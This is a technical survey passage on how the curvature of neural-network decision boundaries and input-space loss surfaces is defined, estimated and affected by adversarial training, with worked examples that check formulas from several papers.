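Paiton and colleagues derived a different formula, which treats the boundary as the graph of a function. They single out the last input value, y, and solve F = 0 for y in terms of the other n − 1 values. The implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth solution y = g(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) exists near z if F changes with y there. Nobody has to find g itself, because differentiating F = 0 gives its derivatives. With subscripts for partial derivatives,

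gᵢ = −Fᵢ/F_y

gᵢⱼ = −(Fᵢⱼ + Fᵢ_y gⱼ + Fⱼ_y gᵢ + F_yy gᵢgⱼ)/F_y.

If ∇g is the vector of first derivatives of g and H_g the matrix of its second derivatives, the shape operator is

S = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹H_g/√(1 + ‖∇g‖²).

The extra factors correct for the slope of the graph. For example, a sphere of radius 2 around the origin has two principal curvatures of 0.5 at every point. At the point (√3, 0, 1), the surface is steep along x₁, with ∇g = (−√3, 0), and the second derivatives of g are −4 along x₁ and −1 along x₂. If we used these derivatives alone to measure curvature, the sphere would appear to bend four times as much along x₁ as along x₂. The matrix I + ∇g∇gᵀ has diagonal entries 4 and 1, and the square root is 2, so S gives a curvature of 0.5 in both directions.

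The formula divides by the rate at which F changes with y, so it becomes unstable when that rate is close to zero. Paiton and colleagues suggest rotating the axes first. If the new y-axis points opposite to ∇F, then ∇g is zero, F_y is −‖∇F‖, and the graph formula simplifies to the tangent part of −H/‖∇F‖. This is the level-set formula with the minus sign the convention requires, so the two methods should always agree.

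### Testing the formulas on a sphere

Paiton and colleagues nevertheless say that earlier formulas give wrong curvatures and that only theirs is correct. They tested two alternatives. Poole and colleagues used the level-set formula and specified that the vector in P is the unit normal. The projection printed in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis and in the 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues is I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without the division by the gradient's length.

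The test uses F(x) = x·x at radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. Paiton and colleagues computed the average absolute difference between 1/r and each formula's eigenvalues. For example, the difference for Poole and colleagues' formula was 5 for a circle of radius 0.1 and 0.1 for a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1.

The errors arise because the test includes an extra zero eigenvalue in its average. On the sphere, ∇F = 2x, which has length 2r, and H = 2I, so the level-set formula gives 2P/(2r) = P/r. This matrix has n − 1 eigenvalues of 1/r and one eigenvalue of zero along the normal. Including the zero lowers the average by (1/r)/n = 1/(nr), which matches the error for all nine combinations of dimension and radius in the table. The zero is not a principal curvature, because the normal direction is not tangent to the sphere. Poole and colleagues count only the other n −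 1 eigenvalues as principal curvatures, and those are correct.

Paiton and colleagues' derivation leads to the same conclusion. Before turning to graphs, they prove that the curvature of any surface F = 0 along tangent directions is minus the Hessian of F divided by the length of ∇F. They argue that projecting the Hessian uses the wrong normal, because the graph of a network's output has a different normal from the decision boundary. But the level-set formula takes its normal from ∇F, which lies entirely in the input space and is perpendicular to the boundary.

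A second test, on a hyperboloid, compares the products of the principal curvatures. The normalised projection always has a zero eigenvalue, so the product of all its eigenvalues is zero for every surface. The formula scores badly on this test, as on the first, because the test includes a direction that should have been left out.

Leaving the gradient unnormalised in P is a mistake. For n = 3 and r = 2, the gradient at the point (2, 0, 0) is (4, 0, 0), so the printed P has 1 − 16 = −15 on its diagonal for the normal direction and 1 for each tangent direction. This matrix is not a projection, because applying it twice to a normal vector multiplies the vector by 225 instead of removing it. The Hessian contributes a factor of 2, and dividing by the gradient's length of 4 gives 225 × 2/4 = 112.5 along the normal, where the correct value is 0.

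| Formula | Tangent eigenvalues | Normal eigenvalue | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set formula, normal direction dropped | 0.5 and 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Level-set formula, normal direction included | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Unnormalised gradient in P | 0.5 and 0.5 | 112.5 | 37.3 |
| Graph formula | 0.5 and 0.5 | None | 0 |

The false value also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing F by 4 leaves the sphere unchanged but reduces the gradient's length to 1, which changes the false value from 112.5 to zero. For steep networks, the false value grows roughly with the cube of the gradient's length if the second derivative of F along the normal stays the same. The tangent values are correct for the sphere because F has no mixed second derivatives between the normal and tangent directions. A general boundary has these mixed derivatives, which would distort the tangent values too.

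The missing division may only be a misprint. Both works call P the projection onto the tangent space, which is true only if the gradient has unit length, and both take the nonzero eigenvalues as the principal curvatures. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the curvatures correctly in practice.

The paper's test results don't settle the question, because the errors it lists for this formula differ from those the printed version gives. For a circle of radius 1, the printed formula gives eigenvalues of 1 and 9, for an average error of 4, but the table lists 24. For a ten-dimensional sphere of the same radius, the average error should fall to 0.8, but the table lists 150.

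Testing on a sphere also misses an error in the graph formula that Paiton and colleagues print. Both mixed terms of gᵢⱼ contain Fⱼ_y, but one should contain Fᵢ_y, so the matrix is generally asymmetric, whereas a matrix of second derivatives must be symmetric. The error has no effect on a sphere, where those mixed derivatives are zero, or when the axes are rotated so that ∇g is zero. For a decision boundary, the level-set formula with a unit normal is simpler and gives the correct values, as long as the zero value along the normal is left out.

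### Curvature within a chosen subspace

The few strongly curved directions may matter more than the thousands of flat ones. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved principal directions at boundary points near 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that these images shared most strongly. For LeNet, adversarial perturbations had 64% of their length within the span of these directions, compared with 25% for random noise. The noise figure is close to the 26% expected by chance (√(200/3,072)), so the attacks moved disproportionately in directions where the boundary curves.

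Paiton and colleagues define curvature within any chosen subspace. They take k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace and use them as the rows of a matrix W. The eigenvalues of the k × k matrix WSWᵀ are the subspace principal curvatures. If the subspace is tangent to the boundary, they all lie between the boundary's smallest and largest principal curvatures. In the three-input example, with principal curvatures of 1 along x₁ and −0.5 along x₂, the direction halfway between x₁ and x₂ has a curvature of 0.25.

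A subspace that is partly normal to the boundary gives curvature values that are too small. For example, the direction halfway between x₁ and the normal x₃ gets a value of 0.5, although its tangent part lies along x₁, where the curvature is 1. Dividing by the squared length of the tangent part, which is ½, gives the correct value. Moosavi Dezfooli includes this correction when averaging over a subspace. However, the printed expression omits the division by ‖∇F‖, so the size of the result depends on the scale of the scores.

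The correction matters for the subspaces that Paiton and colleagues build from adversarial perturbations, because the perturbation that leads to the nearest boundary point is normal to the boundary there and contributes a zero.

A random tangent direction usually has only a small component along each principal direction, so its curvature tends to be close to the mean of the principal curvatures. A random subspace of a few dimensions can therefore look flat even if the boundary bends sharply in some direction. Consistent with this, Paiton and colleagues found stronger curvature in adversarial subspaces than in random ones.

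*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* uses the terms "principal direction" and "principal curvature" differently. Its principal directions are one set of axes shared by all images. The principal curvature of an axis is the boundary's curvature along the tangent part of that axis, averaged over many boundary points. If this average is near zero, the boundary may be flat along the axis at every point, or it may bend towards some images and away from others.

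### Inscribed balls

Principal curvatures describe the boundary only very close to one point. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define curvature so that it also depends on the rest of the boundary. At a point p on the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball that touches p and lies entirely within the region of one class, then do the same for the other class. They keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature of the whole boundary is 1 divided by the smallest such radius over all points on the boundary.

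A flat boundary has zero curvature by this definition, because balls of any size fit on both sides. For a boundary made of spheres of radius R, the 2016 paper gives a curvature of 1/R, provided that the spheres are far enough apart. Their spacing affects this curvature but not the principal curvatures. If two spheres of radius 2 are separated by a gap of 0.2, every principal curvature still has a size of 0.5, but a ball in the gap can have a radius of at most 0.1, so the inscribed-ball curvature is 10.

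The two measures differ more when a region is thin and flat. If one class occupies the space between two parallel planes 0.1 apart, every principal curvature is zero, but the inscribed-ball curvature is 20. A local measurement at one plane can't detect the other, even though it is only a small step away. Inscribed-ball curvature therefore depends on both how much the boundary bends and how close its separate parts are, and these two effects can't be distinguished from its value alone.

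This measure is useful in proofs because a single number limits the shape of the boundary everywhere, and the 2016 paper uses it in a theorem about random noise. It is impractical to compute for a deep network because that would require examining the entire boundary, and one narrow gap far from any realistic image could determine the result. Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis gives an intermediate version that requires the boundary to stay inside a disk of a given radius only within a limited distance of each image and only in certain slices.

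### Computation and the choice of point

Software can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector by differentiating the gradient, without storing the whole matrix. Finding all the principal curvatures for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 such products, followed by an eigenvalue calculation on the full matrix. For an ImageNet input of 150,528 values, the matrix would have about 23 billion entries and fill roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes each.

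Samples are therefore small, especially for large networks. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 CIFAR-10 images, with ten adversarial directions each, on a ResNet-50. On a larger WideResNet, they used ten images and eight-dimensional subspaces. Fawzi and colleagues could include 1,000 images in 2017 because their networks, LeNet and NiN, were much smaller.

To save time, Fawzi and colleagues' detector skips the search for a boundary point and evaluates the level-set formula at the image. This gives the curvature of the surface through the image on which F is constant, which may differ from the boundary's curvature. With F(x) = ‖x‖² − 4 in two dimensions, the boundary is a circle of radius 2 and has curvature 0.5, but the surface through (1, 0) is a circle of radius 1, so the shortcut gives a curvature of 1. The approximation is better for images close to the boundary. The detector's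 accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long.

The measured curvature also depends on which boundary points are chosen. Poole and colleagues started from random inputs and adjusted each one to bring F² to zero, so their boundary points had no particular relation to real images. Paiton and colleagues found higher mean curvature at boundary points reached by an attack than at those on the line between two test images. An average over one kind of point therefore does not estimate the curvature of the whole boundary.

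With more than two classes, the attack also determines which pair of classes F compares. Boundaries between different pairs can meet at a corner where a third class ties with both. Each F is still smooth there and still gives principal curvatures, but for a surface that stops being the network's decision boundary at the corner.

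## Curvature of the loss over the inputs, and networks made of flat pieces

To measure how the boundary bends, a researcher has to find a boundary point and choose a pair of classes. Many studies avoid both steps by computing the input Hessian of the loss at the image. The loss is a single number however many classes there are, and PGD attacks try to increase it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the sorted eigenvalues of this Hessian the curvature profile. In their CIFAR-10 network, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large.

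### How the softmax bends the loss

For a photograph of a cat, let p be the probability of "cat" and H the input Hessian of F. Differentiating the loss log(1 + e^(−F)) twice gives

H_loss = p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ − (1 − p)H.

The first term comes from the softmax and the logarithm, and for a linear classifier it is the whole Hessian. The second term contains the curvature of F multiplied by 1 − p, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct. The loss Hessian can therefore be large even if the boundary is flat, and it can be tiny even if the boundary bends sharply.

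In the circle example, where F = c(‖x‖² − 4), the boundary is a circle of radius 2 whether c is 1 or 10. Raising c from 1 to 10 lowers the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian from 0.28 to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at the correctly classified point (1, 0), but raises it from 5 to 410 at the boundary point (2, 0).

In the special case of a two-class network, the boundary's principal curvatures can be computed from the derivatives of the loss. At a boundary point, the first term of the loss Hessian vanishes along tangent directions. The remaining term and the loss gradient both carry a factor of ½, which cancels when the remaining term is divided by the gradient's length, leaving the principal curvatures. At (2, 0) the ratio is 1/2 for c = 1 and 10/20, also 1/2, for c = 10. With more classes, this division generally does not give the curvatures, because the loss also depends on the scores of classes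 that do not define that piece of boundary.

For a ReLU network the second term is zero at almost every input, because F is linear in a small region around it. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, give the exact Hessian for any number of classes:

H_loss = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where the columns of W are the input gradients of the logits and p is the list of class probabilities. Everything in this formula comes from first derivatives and confidence. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, had already proved that such a Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and a rank of at most about the number of classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, which removes one more dimension, so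 a ten-class network has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues out of 3,072. An exact profile with only a few large eigenvalues is thus a property of the formula, and training has little to do with it.

Singla and colleagues also proved that, with many classes and a confident prediction, the Hessian has nearly rank one and its main eigenvector is almost parallel to the loss gradient. If the leftover probability is spread evenly over the wrong classes, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ to the next largest is about the number of classes, or roughly 1,000 for ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a weaker alignment in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where the cosine between the gradient and the main eigenvector averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

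A network's confidence can also make its loss look flat on one set of images and sharply curved on another. Yao and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with eight different batch sizes. The largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on training images and from 100 to 240 on test images. The network classified every training image correctly but only 77% to 79% of the test images, so its loss was far from zero on many test images. Much of the difference in curvature probably comes from the predicted probabilities in the formula.

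### Estimating the eigenvalues

As with boundary curvature, most estimates need only products of the Hessian with vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the product with a vector z by comparing two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h,

where ℓ is the loss and h sets the length of the step. Each product takes one new backward pass, because the gradient at x can be reused. According to a post on ICLR Blogposts, computing Hz exactly has a cost of the same order as computing a gradient.

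The power iteration that gives a layer's spectral norm also finds the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value. Each step multiplies a vector v by H and rescales it to length 1, and at the end vᵀHv gives the eigenvalue with its sign. Ten steps shrink v's component along the second eigenvector, relative to that along the first, about a thousandfold if the second eigenvalue is half as large in absolute value, but by only 10% if it is 99% as large. Yao and colleagues continued until the relative error was 0.0001. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) used a fixed 50 steps for a Hessian over the weights.

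Lanczos iteration combines the vectors from all its steps to find several leading eigenvalues at once. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) applied it to an input Hessian averaged over a dataset. The largest eigenvalue of an averaged matrix is at most the average of the largest eigenvalues, and it can be much smaller if the loss curves in different directions for different images.

Averaging ‖Hz‖² over many random vectors z estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is also the sum of its squared entries. This works if the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, because the components of z along the eigenvectors of H are then independent standard normal draws too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 draws, which gives a typical error of about 14% when one eigenvalue dominates. For a CIFAR-10 image, z has a length of about 55, so the same h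 gives a step about 55 times as long as with a unit vector.

| Measurement for one CIFAR-10 image | Backward passes |
|---|---|
| One product Hz, by finite differences | 2 |
| Largest eigenvalue, 50 steps of power iteration | about 51 |
| Sum of squared eigenvalues, 100 probes | 101 |
| All 3,072 eigenvalues | 3,073 |
| Exact loss Hessian of a ReLU network, from its ten logit gradients | 10 |

### Where a ReLU network bends

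A ReLU network bends only where a neuron switches on or off. In the earlier two-neuron example, the gradient of F is (6, −3) everywhere near (1, 1). Across the line x₁ + x₂ = 3, neuron b switches on and the gradient jumps to (5, −4). The jump, (−1, −1), is perpendicular to the line because F is continuous and so has the same slope along the line on both sides.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a general formula for a logit's Hessian as a sum over layers, in which every term contains the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, that derivative is zero except at the kink, where it is undefined. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the derivative at the kink as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* (2021)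 measures the total bending of piecewise-linear functions from the borders between their linear regions, the only places where the Hessian is not zero.

Software that computes the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits will usually return zero without warning. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that earlier Hessian-based methods for finding interactions between input features found none in ReLU networks for this reason. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, so even a boundary that closely follows a sphere has zero curvature at almost every point.

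### Three ways to measure a kink

The simplest case is f(x) = ReLU(x), measured at x = −0.1. The slope is 0 to the left of the kink and 1 to the right. A researcher can estimate the second derivative by taking a finite step, replacing ReLU with a smooth function, or averaging f over random shifts of the input. Each method has a width w, and the table shows how strongly the estimate depends on it.

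| Width w | Finite step, h = w | Softplus, β = 1/w | Gaussian average, standard deviation w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The finite-step estimate is zero until the step crosses the kink, then jumps to almost 10 and falls as 1/h. The true curvature at x = −0.1 is zero. The nonzero values describe how much the slope changes over a distance of roughly w, so a curvature value for a ReLU network means little unless the width is reported with it.

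Averaging over many images does not remove this dependence. Halving a short step h halves the chance of crossing a kink, but it doubles the estimate when a crossing occurs and so quadruples its square, which doubles the average squared estimate. As h shrinks, a small sample of images may contain no crossings and give an estimate of zero, while the average over all images keeps growing. Rounding errors also limit how small h can be, because the method subtracts two nearly equal gradients and divides by a small number.

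Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defend a finite h by arguing that an attacker moves a finite distance, so very local variations of the loss may be irrelevant. This is a good reason to match h to the size of the attack. But in their CIFAR-10 training experiments, they set h to 1.5 for pixel values between 0 and 255, along a direction of length 1. Taken literally, these settings move each of the 3,072 values by about 0.03 levels, roughly 300 times less than the eight-level attack they used for testing.

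Recent measurements of curvature over the weights show how much the step size can matter. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), changing the step size halved the measured curvature along one direction, from 0.0032 to 0.0016. The loss still curved more along that direction than along two random ones, by factors of 4.5 and 7.4 at one step size and 4.0 and 5.1 at the other. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that the estimate changed markedly at the smallest step and levelled off at larger ones. Comparisons made with one step size may therefore be safer than absolute values, but checking this requires a sweep over several values of h.

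When a finite step crosses kinks, doubling z need not double the estimated Hz, so the estimates no longer come from a single matrix. Power iteration may then fail to converge, and its result is only approximately an eigenvalue.

Smooth activations make the second derivative well defined. Softplus is log(1 + e^(βx))/β, and its second derivative peaks at β/4. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. ELU equals x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 for negative ones, so its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps at zero. Training with one of these functions gives exact Hessians for the network in use, although that network is no longer a ReLU network.

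Another option is to replace ReLU with softplus after training. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) did this to search for altered images, then checked the results on the original ReLU network. A large β keeps the network close to the original function but produces tall, narrow spikes of curvature that a sample of images can miss. A small β spreads the curvature out but changes the outputs. At an input of zero, softplus gives 0.69/β instead of 0, and the error can build up from layer to layer.

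Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, instead smooth the output of the whole network. Averaging the Hessians at many nearby points doesn't help, because each of them is zero. Their method averages the function over Gaussian shifts δ with standard deviation σ and takes the Hessian of the result. An extension of Stein's lemma gives this Hessian using only gradients of the original network:

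average of δ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ/σ².

If the gradient tends to be larger on one side of x than on the other, it correlates with δ, and this correlation measures the bending. The full matrix is impractical to store for large images, but multiplying it by a vector takes only dot products with the sampled gradients.

Torop and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by predicting the logit of the chosen class within a distance of 0.25 from each image. The mean squared error was 0.30 with the ordinary gradient, 0.013 with the averaged gradient, and 0.00098 with the averaged gradient and Hessian. The corresponding softplus approximation had an error of 0.0021, even though they tried more than 100 values of β and only three of σ. Most of the improvement came from averaging the gradient, which suggests that the slope at a single point poorly predicts the logit over this distance.

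Sampling describes a ReLU network over a chosen neighbourhood best, if there is enough compute for the many gradient evaluations. Finite steps take less compute when only a few directions matter. Smooth activations suit exact calculations, such as those of principal curvatures, if the researcher can choose the activation before training.

### Normalised curvature

A Hessian grows with the scale of the function. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore define normalised curvature as

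C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖/(‖∇f(x)‖ + ε₀),

where the numerator is the Hessian's spectral norm, its largest absolute eigenvalue, and ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying f by k multiplies both norms by k, so C hardly changes. For F in the circle example, both norms are 2c at (1, 0), and C is 1 for every c.

Normalised curvature C at a boundary point is at least as large as the largest principal curvature, because it also includes the normal direction. In the earlier three-input example, the Hessian's largest entry was 6 and the gradient's length was 2, so C was 3. The boundary's principal curvatures were 1 and −0.5.

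Srinivas and colleagues apply the definition to the loss, but the resulting measure changes when the logits are rescaled. For a linear two-class classifier, the loss Hessian has norm p(1 − p)‖w‖² and the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct class. Their ratio is p‖w‖, so on a confidently correct image, where p is close to 1, the normalised curvature of the loss is almost exactly the gradient sharpness of F. The same holds for a two-class ReLU network at almost every input, with ‖∇F‖ in place of ‖w‖.

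This cancellation may explain why, in the paper's ResNet-18 results, normalised curvature differed by only about 2.5% between training and test images, even though the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times as large on test images. The factor 1 − p, which differs most between the two sets, cancels out of normalised curvature. The linear case also contradicts a remark in the appendix to *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) that the loss has lower curvature than the logits, since linear logits have no curvature.

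To limit C without using any data, Srinivas and colleagues combine the curvatures of the layers. For two functions of one variable, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′)f₁′.

The first layer contributes its normalised curvature. Each later layer contributes its own normalised curvature multiplied by the slopes of all the earlier layers, because steep earlier layers squeeze its bend into a shorter stretch of input. The printed formula also multiplies by the layer's own slope, which makes the limit too low when that slope is below 1. The appendix's derivation correctly leaves that slope out.

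For wider networks, the paper replaces slopes with spectral norms and multiplies each term by the layer's width. Linear layers have no curvature, and a softplus layer has curvature of at most β. With two softplus layers of 100 neurons, each following a linear layer of spectral norm 2, the upper bound on the network's curvature is 200β + 400β = 600β. This bound is loose because it uses products of spectral norms, which are themselves loose bounds, and it grows to infinity as softplus approaches ReLU.

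The extension to wider networks is also incorrect. A counterexample is f(x) = softplus(x) + softplus(−x) with β = 1, a network with two hidden neurons. The formula limits its normalised curvature to 2√2, about 2.8. At x = 0 the two slopes cancel, so f′ is zero, but f″ is ½. Ignoring the small constant ε₀, the normalised curvature there is infinite. The proof does not account for neurons whose slopes cancel. Limits on the Hessian alone avoid this problem, and *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* derives them for networks with differentiable activations. The flawed formula's terms, β and the layers' slopes, can still serve as a training penalty because reducing them reduces the bending.

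Normalised curvature, C, describes the loss at one point, while an attack moves the input some distance. The paper's main text states that the error of a linear approximation over a distance r, divided by the gradient's length, is at most ½r² times the largest C. This bound fails for e^x. Its normalised curvature is 1 everywhere, but the error from x = 0 to x = 1 is 0.72, which exceeds the bound of 0.5. The appendix's derivation includes the missing factor, e^(rC), which allows for growth of the gradient along the way. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how fast derivatives beyond the second grow.

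### Local linearity error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error over a distance directly. They define it as the largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane at the image, for any perturbation δ within a radius ε:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

No perturbation δ within the radius can change the loss by more than |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. The definition of γ needs only first derivatives, and it works in the l∞ norm as well as in l2. Qin and colleagues search for the worst perturbation with 50 steps of PGD, which takes about 51 backward passes. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured value is a lower bound on γ.

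Kinks cause less trouble here than in a Hessian estimate. For ReLU(x) at x = −0.1, the error is 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for radii of 0.05, 0.2 and 1, respectively. It grows gradually once the radius passes the kink, whereas the Hessian estimate jumps to 10. The value still depends on the radius, but if an attack has a stated maximum size, that size is a natural choice.

Local linearity error is therefore better than a Hessian for judging whether the gradient at an image reliably predicts the effect of an attack of that size. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that networks adversarially trained with one or two PGD steps had errors of around 10 and a robust accuracy of 0%, while those trained with four or more steps had errors of around 0.1 and a robust accuracy of about 46%. A Hessian is more useful for finding the directions in which the loss bends, or for separating the softmax's contribution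 to the curvature from the network's.

The softmax affects this measure too. Suppose F is linear and an attack can lower it from 3 to −3. The loss rises by 3, but its tangent plane rises by only 0.28, so γ is at least 2.7. The same definition applied to F would give zero.

A version that takes less compute uses no gradients. It draws two random points near the image, chooses a point on the line between them, and squares the difference between the loss there and the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues averaged this error over 10,000 ImageNet images and found that it was about 100 times smaller for two robust networks than for an ordinarily trained one. For the adversarially trained network, the mean was 0.0000082 and the standard deviation was about six times as large, so a small number of images probably account for much of the average. Random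 points are unlikely to lie in the few directions where the loss bends most, which the worst-case version is designed to find.

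## What adversarial training does to the boundary

The measurements of LeNet and NiN showed that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks are flat in most directions near a photograph and bend sharply in a few. Fawzi and colleagues also took the curved directions shared by their 100 training images and tested them at boundary points near 1,000 other images. There too, LeNet's boundary curved much more along the leading shared directions than along random ones. The shared directions look like small patches of stripes when displayed as pictures.

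In both networks, adversarial perturbations had at least 60% of their length within the span of the 200 strongest shared directions, compared with only about 10% for the difference between two randomly chosen photographs. LeNet also made more errors when noise lay within these directions than when noise of the same size lay outside them.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* proposes that the network uses the curved directions as features. Moving an image along a flat direction barely changed any class score over a wide range of distances, while moving it along a curved direction changed the scores substantially. If this is right, adversarial training can't remove a network's sensitivity to its curved directions without also removing information the network uses to classify.

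The choice of directions also affects how a boundary looks in a picture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices through the input space around a single image in which the boundary ranges from highly curved to flat. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image. A fair comparison between two networks therefore requires choosing the directions in the same way for both.

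### Fine-tuning on adversarial images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them further on images perturbed with DeepFool. The extra training lasted 20 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They chose this over adversarial training from scratch to separate the effect of adversarial images from other changes during a full training run.

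After adversarial fine-tuning, the decision boundary was flatter and farther from the image in slices spanned by the boundary's normal and a random direction. The large eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, also shrank substantially on both datasets.

Smaller scores could also shrink the Hessian without straightening F, but another of their measurements suggests that F did become straighter. The average cosine between the loss gradient and the Hessian's main eigenvector rose from 0.43 to 0.90. In a two-class network with a linear F, this cosine is 1, because all of the loss's curvature comes from the softmax and lies along the gradient. Shrinking the scores would tend to lower the cosine, because it weakens the softmax's contribution to the curvature relative to F's.

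After fine-tuning, simple attacks worked almost as well as elaborate ones. The simplest was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under four attacks with an l∞ limit of 4/255.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
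| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Replacing FGSM with 20-step PGD lowered accuracy by 37.8 percentage points before fine-tuning but by only 4.1 points afterwards. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, which gives it an advantage over FGSM only if the gradient changes along the way.

For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = 1.5 − x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₁x₂, and let an attacker start at (0, 0) and change each value by up to 1. The gradient there is (−1, −0.1), so FGSM raises both values and ends at (1, 1), where F is 1.4 and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves first to (0.25, 0.25), where the derivative with respect to x₂ is +0.15. It then lowers x₂ while still raising x₁ and ends at (1, −1), where F is −0.4 and the network's answer is wrong. Without the x₁x₂ term, the gradient would be the same everywhere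 and both attacks would end at (1, 1).

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the result as somewhat paradoxical, because the fine-tuned network is more robust and yet easier to fool, in the sense that complex attacks do little better than simple ones. This small gap is evidence that the loss is nearly linear over the distance of the attack, but it is only indirect evidence about the shape of the boundary.

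### Measuring the boundary itself

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary and its curvature in two CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16. They compared a version of each network trained without adversarial images to one trained with adversarial perturbations of size 0.5. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for 50 perpendicular perturbations that each reached the boundary.

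The next table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the search reached the ResNet-50's boundary within a given l2 distance. The counts come from dividing the network's accuracy at each distance, as given in the paper, by its accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.25% after ordinary training and 90.83% after adversarial training.

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
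|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The true counts could be higher, because the search may miss closer boundary points. Even so, adversarial training clearly moved the boundary away from the images, and not just in the most vulnerable direction.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within the span of the perturbations they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, and it varied less in the adversarially trained network. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial inputs sit in isolated pockets or on thin spikes of the boundary. However, the distances cover only boundary points with valid pixel values. As few as 40% of the sampled directions led to such points in the ordinary network, and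 as few as 60% in the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training made the decision boundary flatter, both at points reached by an attack and at points between two test images. It flattened the boundary more near the images than far from them. In both networks, every boundary point had some positive and some negative principal curvatures. The curvature measurements on the ResNet-50 used 50 of the images and ten perturbations for each.

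The ordinary network's mean curvature near images tended to be negative, as in LeNet and NiN. So when Paiton and colleagues report higher mean curvature at points reached by an attack, they must mean higher in absolute value.

Within the span of the adversarial perturbations, the ordinary network's boundary was much more curved than the adversarially trained network's. The difference was smaller within random subspaces, so a study that sampled only random directions could miss much of the effect.

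Some of the flattening could be a side effect of the boundary being farther from the images. The median distance to the nearest boundary point found was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Enlarging a shape five times divides its curvatures by five, so the measured curvature would fall even if adversarial training enlarged the region around each image without changing its shape. Multiplying each image's curvature by its distance to the boundary would correct for this, but Paiton and colleagues report the two quantities separately.

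The paper concludes that the training method affects the boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy does. The two ordinarily trained networks had similar boundary distances despite different architectures. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet's boundary was farther from the images than the ResNet-50's, but this difference was much smaller than the one between training methods. The curvature results were also similar for both architectures. The evidence comes from four networks of two related designs, and the curvature results for the WideResNet come from only ten images.

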